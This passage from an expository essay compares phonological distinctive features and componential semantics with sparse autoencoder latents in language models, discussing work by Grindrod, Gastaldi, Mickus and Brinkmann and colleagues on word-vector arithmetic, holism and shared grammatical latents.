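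Distances of this kind are closely connected with vector arithmetic. If voicing has its own direction, then subtracting the vector for /t/ from the vector for /d/ should isolate it, and adding the result to /p/ should give /b/:

d − t + p ≈ b

With the rows of the six-sound table as vectors, this holds exactly: (1, 0, 0) − (0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 1). It also holds in any space where the squared distance between two sounds equals the number of features on which they differ. The four sounds, in the order p, b, d, t, then form a quadrilateral with squared sides of 1 and squared diagonals of 2. For any four points, the sum of the squared sides minus the sum of the squared diagonals equals four times the squared distance between the midpoints of the diagonals. Here the difference is 4 − 4 = 0, so the midpoints coincide. This means (p + d)/2 = (b + t)/2, which rearranges to b − p + t = d.

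A rank correlation of 0.75 for vowels is much weaker than an exact match, so it doesn't establish the equation for consonants. Even if the equation held, it would not show that voicing is binary, because the same direction could represent every degree of voicing, with /t/ and /d/ as two points along it.

Feature combinations missing from English would make a more demanding test. Adding t − d to the vector for /m/ should give a voiceless /m/, which English doesn't use to distinguish words. Jakobson and colleagues note that Kuanyama, a language of south-western Africa, has voiceless nasals. If a network trained only on English responded to the new vector as it responds to a recorded voiceless /m/, voicing and nasality would be separable in the network even though they are dependent in its training data.

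### What phonologists chose and what an SAE learns

New Savanna's blog post *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks* (2023) compares phonology with interpretability research. English has between 38 and 49 phonemes, depending on the variety, and 14 distinctive features are enough to describe them. The post suggests that a few hundred neurons represent tens of thousands of features in the same way, by taking part in many different combinations. In this analogy, a distinctive feature corresponds to a neuron and a phoneme to a feature of the network.

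The analogy explains how a few units can describe many things, but it leaves out superposition. Phonemes combine their features without interference, because a phoneme has only one value for each feature and a listener identifies one phoneme at a time. A network has to store several of its features at once. If we compare distinctive features with SAE latents instead, which goes beyond what the post claims, the main differences are these:

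| | Distinctive features | SAE latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they describe | A closed list, such as 42 phonemes | Activation vectors from an open-ended range of texts |
| Criterion | Telling every unit apart from every other | Rebuilding the vectors from few active latents |
| Number | Fewer than the units, such as 11 for 42 | Usually more than the entries in the vector |
| When the property is absent | The opposite value, which also helps identify the sound | Zero, which adds nothing to the reconstruction |
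| Meaning | Defined by how people make and hear the sound | Described by a researcher after training |

The difference in criterion matters even for the six sounds. Suppose a network stored them exactly as in the table, with one perpendicular direction per feature. An SAE with three latents could learn the three features. An SAE with five latents could instead learn one latent for each sound except /t/, whose vector is zero. A ReLU encoder can do this because the six sounds are corners of a cube, and a flat boundary can cut off any one corner. Both dictionaries reconstruct the sounds perfectly:

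| Dictionary | Average active latents | Average sum of activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three features | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Five separate sounds | 0.83 | 1.09 |

The second dictionary has the lower sparsity penalty, so training would favour it. Its latents are the phonological version of Smith's "red circle" latents. It identifies every phoneme but does not represent that /b/ differs from /p/ in the same way that /d/ differs from /t/, the relation that led Jakobson and colleagues to features.

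In *What's Natural About Natural Classes?*, Pepe trained a kind of SAE on phonemes directly. The input for each of 50 common phonemes was a list of the sounds it tends to turn into as languages change, taken from a database of about 13,000 such changes. The network had 15 latents, and Pepe divided each latent's activations into "on" and "off". The network reconstructed the lists perfectly with far fewer features than the 28 in the standard set he used for comparison.

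But the latents captured natural classes less well than the standard features did. One responded to nasals and fricatives, for example, and another to all vowels and some consonants from the back of the mouth. Perfect reconstruction doesn't require natural features here, because 15 binary latents have 32,768 possible combinations, which allows many ways to tell 50 phonemes apart. The input may also be part of the reason, since it describes how sounds change over the centuries rather than which sounds behave alike in a language today.

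Park and colleagues' method resembles phonological analysis more than an SAE does. Their counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", serve the same purpose as minimal pairs. Phonologists could check in this way that their features separated every pair of English consonants, but researchers who study a language model have to choose which contrasts to test and have no complete list to check for missing ones.

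## Are word meanings built from features or fixed by relations?

Linguists also tried to describe the meanings of words with small sets of two-valued features, an approach they call componential analysis. In such an analysis, "bachelor" combines the components human, male, adult and unmarried. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, cites a 1963 article by Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor as an example of the approach. Some words fit a table as neatly as phonemes do:

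| Word | Human | Male | Adult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| boy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| girl | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most words don't break down neatly into features of meaning. A language has a few dozen phonemes but tens of thousands of words, and there is no agreed list of the components that distinguish "spoon" from "fork" or "walk" from "stroll".

Applied to words, Saussure's view of linguistic units implies that a word's value depends on its place among other words. English has separate words for "river" and "stream", but Gastaldi (2021) points out in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?* that some languages don't draw this distinction. If English lost the word "stream", "river" would probably come to cover small watercourses too, so a change elsewhere in the vocabulary would change its meaning.

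Philosophers call a theory of meaning holistic if it says that the relations among a language's expressions partly determine what they mean. Atomists hold that each expression could have its meaning even if no other expression had one. Componential analysis is compatible with holism, as Grindrod notes, but most of its supporters have not been holists. They assume that "bachelor" is related to the component "man" and that "breakfast" isn't.

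### One equation, two readings

Word-vector arithmetic seems to support both views. If word meanings are built from features, king − man + woman ≈ queen because subtracting "man" removes "male" and adding "woman" supplies "female". Grindrod interprets the result as evidence of a gender direction.

Gastaldi compares it with what Saussure called analogy. Latin speakers once said *honōs* ("honour"), with the accusative *honōsem*. A sound change turned *honōsem* into *honōrem*, and speakers then replaced *honōs* with *honor*, following the pattern of *ōrātor* ("speaker"):

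ōrātōrem : ōrātor = honōrem : honor

This proportion requires only that two pairs of words differ in the same way.

We can't choose between the readings from the equation alone. Suppose it holds exactly, and measure every vector from "man". Two vectors are then enough to describe all four words, but we can choose them in several ways:

| Word | Built from "royal" and "female" | Built from k and q |
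| --- | --- | --- |
| man | 0 | 0 |
| woman | female | q − k |
| king | royal | k |
| queen | royal + female | q |

Both columns satisfy the equation. In the right-hand column, "king" and "queen" are basic, and "woman" is "queen" minus "king". This description needs a negative amount of k, which the equation allows but the rules of an SAE do not.

Defining meaning by relations doesn't rule out directions either. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (Stine and Deitrick, 2025) treats the meaning of a set of symbols as a network of distances between them, which doesn't depend on particular coordinates or dimensions. A complete list of straight-line distances fixes the arrangement of the points, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts. The four words still form a parallelogram after any of these changes, so there is still a gender direction, though it may point somewhere else. The distances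 don't determine a zero point, which the relational view doesn't need because it only uses differences. Componential analysis does need one, because it also claims that a word can lack a feature.

The arithmetic is also only approximate. In Gastaldi's example, "house" − "city" + "countryside" lands nearest to "farmhouse", but reversing the steps from "farmhouse" leads to "bungalow" instead of "house".

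### Structuralist readings of language models

Gastaldi argues that similarity between word vectors is a by-product of a system of contrasts. For example, "house" differs from "houses" in the way "foot" differs from "feet", and from "farmhouse" in the way "city" differs from "countryside". He holds that a word's content depends on its position along many such axes of contrast at once. His evidence is published results on word2vec, an early method for training word vectors, and plots of word pairs he selected. These results are consistent with structuralism, but a supporter of componential analysis could call the same axes components.

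He takes his preferred model for these axes from the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev, who didn't require them to be binary. Hjelmslev described the grammatical cases of Tabassaran, a language of the Caucasus, using three axes with five, six and two values. Of the 60 possible combinations, 52 occur, a far larger share than in the binary description of Russian phonemes, so the axes are close to independent in the list of cases.

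Hjelmslev's values can also overlap. The English genitive, as in "John's book", has a narrow range of uses, while the plain form can appear almost anywhere, including in "the book of John". A noun without the ending can therefore still express possession, and a latent that recorded only whether the ending is present would miss those cases.

Gastaldi and Pellissier (2021), in *The calculus of language*, try to derive a word's content from its paradigm, the set of words that could replace it at a given position. In a sentence such as "the boy ran home", the paradigm of "boy" includes "girl" and "man". They distinguish three kinds of content:

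- Syntactic content is the restriction to words that fit the sentence, which excludes "from" or "have".
- Characteristic content consists of the properties that members of the paradigm share, such as being able to run. An unknown word in the same position would take on these properties.
- Informational content comes from choosing one member of the paradigm over the others.

The last kind can be calculated. In the Google Books figures they use, "boy" has a probability of 0.00010, "girl" 0.00013 and "man" 0.00063. If these three words were the whole paradigm, choosing "boy" from it would carry 3.1 bits and choosing "man" only 0.4. Choosing this paradigm over the rest of the vocabulary would carry another 10.2 bits.

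Characteristic content resembles a set of components, except that a word gets it by belonging to a class. So a relational theory can accept features as long as it derives them from relations. Gastaldi and Pellissier argue from example sentences, and they acknowledge that the derivation is circular. To find the paradigm of "has" in "one girl has gone", we need to know that "girl" is singular. But we know that "girl" is singular because "boy" can replace it and "boys" can't, and that depends on the paradigm of "has".

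Mickus (2024), in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*, finds paradigms directly in a language model's output. For the gap in "On …, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", a good model should give most of the probability to days of the week. He treats the model's word probabilities for the gap as the paradigm, so words belong to it by degree, whereas Gastaldi and Pellissier define paradigms as sets.

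To test this, Mickus trained small models on 20 million sentences from books and Wikipedia. For each gap, he took the most probable words, setting the cut-off so that the original word would be among them about 80% of the time. He then checked whether these words could be the same part of speech as the original. In models that used word order, 84 to 87% could, compared with 72 to 77% in models that ignored it and 47% for the vocabulary as a whole. That baseline is high because many English words can be several parts of speech, which makes the test lenient. The test also covers only the models' output, and a network that assembled every word from components could produce the same probabilities.

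### Strips of printed paper

Grindrod examines what happens inside the network. He and two colleagues had earlier argued that language models embody a form of holism, because they place words with similar meanings close together. On their view, the more nearest neighbours a word shares across two models, the more similarly those models represent its meaning. He claims only that language models suggest this picture of meaning, and leaves open whether it is true of human language.

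SAEs challenge this argument. If an activation vector is a sum of interpretable directions, "king" may get its meaning from "masculine", "royal" and "leader" rather than from its closeness to "queen" and "prince". Context could then add or remove parts. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the network might remove "ferocious" and "large" from "lion" and add "cuddly". Grindrod calls this the feature composition view.

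An SAE rebuilds the vector by adding directions together, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that these directions need not be parts of the meaning. If we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns will be identical, and we can rebuild many words by combining them. But words that share a column only have some letter shapes in common, and we can't infer anything about their meanings from that.

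The analogy refutes the inference from reconstruction alone. Researchers have also found plausible latents in randomly initialised networks, which supports the same conclusion. But some evidence for latents has no counterpart for strips of paper. Adding the Golden Gate Bridge direction makes a model talk about the bridge, while swapping one column of "king" for another would usually produce a misprint. Grindrod accepts that the interpretability of latents counts in favour of the feature composition view.

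### Red without colour

Fodor later rejected the view he had defended with Katz. Grindrod reports that Fodor thought definitions had rarely succeeded beyond "bachelor" and "vixen", and saw little sign that children learn basic meanings before complex ones. Fodor could also appeal to Quine's argument that nobody can separate truths of definition from other truths without circularity. Grindrod thinks that language models weaken these objections. He suggests that definitions may have failed because linguists asked only whether a word's meaning included a component, when the component could contribute by degrees. He also argues that features discovered in large amounts of real text would be a new kind of evidence.

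He finds Fodor's "residuum problem" harder to answer. Everything red is coloured, so "colour" looks like a component of "red". If we take that component away, the remainder should also be a possible meaning, but it is hard to imagine what "red" could mean without "colour". And if the remainder already applies to red things and nothing else, "colour" was redundant.

This objection assumes that every part of a meaning must be a meaning on its own. Phonologists don't assume the same of sounds, since they treat voicing as a feature of /b/ even though nobody can pronounce voicing alone. In Park and colleagues' theory of hierarchies, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part that separates mammals from other animals. Similarly, the vector for "red" would be the vector for "colour" plus a part that separates red from blue and green. No word would need to express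 that second part, and "colour" wouldn't be redundant, because it would supply the part that red shares with blue. But this reply defines the second part by contrast with other colours, which is close to what a relational theory claims.

In language models, the problem also comes in degrees, because a feature's activation can be halved as well as removed. Grindrod asks what "king" could mean with half the usual amount of "royal", but he doesn't endorse an answer. The strength may reflect the model's confidence. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the position along a direction depends on the probability of a concept given the text, so half of "royal" could mean that the text leaves the man's rank uncertain. That would remove the puzzle, but strengths would then describe the model's evidence about a passage, and wouldn't support Grindrod's suggestion that features enter into definitions by degrees.

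### What the latents look like

Grindrod also looked at individual latents. His cleanest example is the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, where only four latents from an SAE on a one-layer model were noticeably active:

| Latent, by its human label | Activation, as a share of its maximum |
| --- | --- |
| "grow" or "grown" | 45% |
| words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
| words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
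| physical or body-related verbs | 8% |

These latents describe the role of "growing" in the sentence, but the one for "grow" supplies most of the word's meaning, so they hardly break the word down.

He then drew 25 latents at random from SAEs on five layers of Gemma-2-2b. Their automatic labels included references to salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations, which are too specific to be building blocks for other meanings. Another 25 latents from a Matryoshka SAE looked little better, even though nesting favours general latents.

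These samples show that the typical latent is not a basic component of meaning, but they are too small to rule out that some latents are. If 1% of the roughly 16,000 latents in one dictionary were basic components, there would be about 160 of them, and a random sample of 25 would include none of them 78% of the time. General components should be active on many words, so a better test would start with a set of related words, such as terms for family members, and check which latents they share. The labels are also a weakness, since Grindrod found that the automatic label for one of the four "growing" latents was partly wrong.

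He suggests that larger dictionaries move further away from basic meanings, because nothing forces an SAE with more latents than there are words to find what words have in common. Peng and colleagues found that some broad latents that had split in medium-sized dictionaries returned in the largest ones, which counts against this as a general rule.

### Atoms or neighbours?

Grindrod concludes that if SAEs suggest anything about meaning, they suggest atomism. Training produces a fixed set of directions, a language model labels each one separately, and the resulting dictionary records no relations between its entries.

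This is a fair description of the list of labels, but the latents themselves are related. They have angles between them, and they tend to fire in groups, a pattern that Li and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues used to sort them. A dictionary can also be hierarchical. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an SAE whose top-level latents have low-level latents beneath them.

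Even in an ordinary SAE, what a latent responds to can depend on which other latents exist. In the example of feature absorption that Grindrod mentions, a latent for women's names doesn't fire on "Lily" because that name has its own latent. This is a flaw of the sparsity penalty, as he says, but it also illustrates the relational view. The latent for women's names covers less because there is a separate latent for "Lily", just as "river" covers less in a language that also has "stream".

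Grindrod proposes adding features to the network of words as further nodes, linked to words and to one another by similarity of meaning. He says this works only if the features are countable, but there is always another direction between any two directions. He answers that most of these directions mean nothing. For example, we wouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". He allows for exceptions, such as the point at which someone counts as "tall".

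Countability matters because his theory compares nearest neighbours. If every direction were a feature, no feature would have a nearest neighbour, since there would always be a closer one. The weekday experiments in *Spokes, not a Ring* support his answer for at least one concept, because the model seemed to use seven states with nothing between them. But salt and air conditioning are an easy case. There may well be a meaningful temperature halfway between "warm" and "hot", and the weekday experiments didn't test such scales.

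The holistic picture can include features if they are countable. That doesn't make it correct, since a network of similarities could equally well result from words that share components. In the table of four words, for example, "man" and "boy" are neighbours because they share two of their three components.

### Shared latents for grammar

In the "growing" example, the ending "-ing" separated most cleanly from the rest. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical parts of this kind in 23 languages. They used Llama 3 8B, trained mainly on English text, and Aya 23 8B, built for those 23 languages. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, and a linear probe for each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, in each language.

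For each probe, they estimated which 32 latents most influenced its output. Up to half of these latents were shared across languages. For two languages, a 50% overlap means they share about 21 of the 32, whereas two random selections of 32 from a dictionary of more than 20,000 latents would rarely share even one. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

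Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages and tested the probes again. Average accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%, so this quarter accounts for most of the drop.

Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the latents for their influence on the same probes. The SAEs may also exaggerate how much the languages share. They were trained on mostly English text, which did little to favor latents specific to Turkish or French, so they represent sentences in those languages largely with latents that suit English. The languages might share fewer latents in SAEs trained on equal amounts of each.

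A translation experiment provides evidence from outside the probes' original data. The model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while the researchers held a single latent at a chosen strength. This was often enough to change the translation's tense, number or gender, and it rarely changed the other two. For some concepts, one latent wasn't enough. The researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language, often beyond the latent's natural range, and some outputs were nonsense. Some latents that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

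The grammatical concepts overlap slightly, with two values of different concepts sharing 13.9% of their multilingual latents on average. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, perhaps because many words mark both, as French *il* ("he") does. So the model can often change one grammatical property without changing the others, even though it doesn't represent them entirely separately.

### Grammar or meaning?

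Grammar suits analysis into components because each category has a short, closed list of values, and speakers often have to choose one. Someone who mentions a ferry in English must use either the singular or the plural, but can leave out its size and colour. In this respect, number and tense are more like voicing in phonology than like the components of "spoon".

Grammatical gender shows that words can share a component that isn't part of their meaning. The word for "moon" is masculine in German (*der Mond*) and feminine in French (*la lune*). A latent that tracks masculine gender in both languages should fire on the German word but not the French one, so it can't represent part of what "moon" means. For pronouns such as "he" and "she", the same latent could reflect a difference in meaning.

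Number and tense usually carry meaning, since a plural normally refers to more than one thing. Arabic, however, has a separate dual form for exactly two things, so an Arabic plural usually means three or more. On the relational view, a word's value depends on its alternatives, so the Arabic plural isn't quite the same as the English one. A latent that responded the same way to both plurals would suggest that the model has a "plural" component that is partly independent of each language's number system. A latent that fired in both languages but responded differently to pairs of things would fit the relational view better.

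To separate grammatical number from the number of things, we could use words for which the two differ. English "trousers" is plural and German *Hose* is singular, but both can refer to one garment. "Furniture" is singular and French *meubles* is plural, but both can refer to several objects. A latent for grammatical plural should fire on "trousers" and *meubles*. A latent for more than one thing should instead fire on "furniture" and *meubles* when the text is about several pieces, and not on "trousers" or *Hose* when the text is about one garment.
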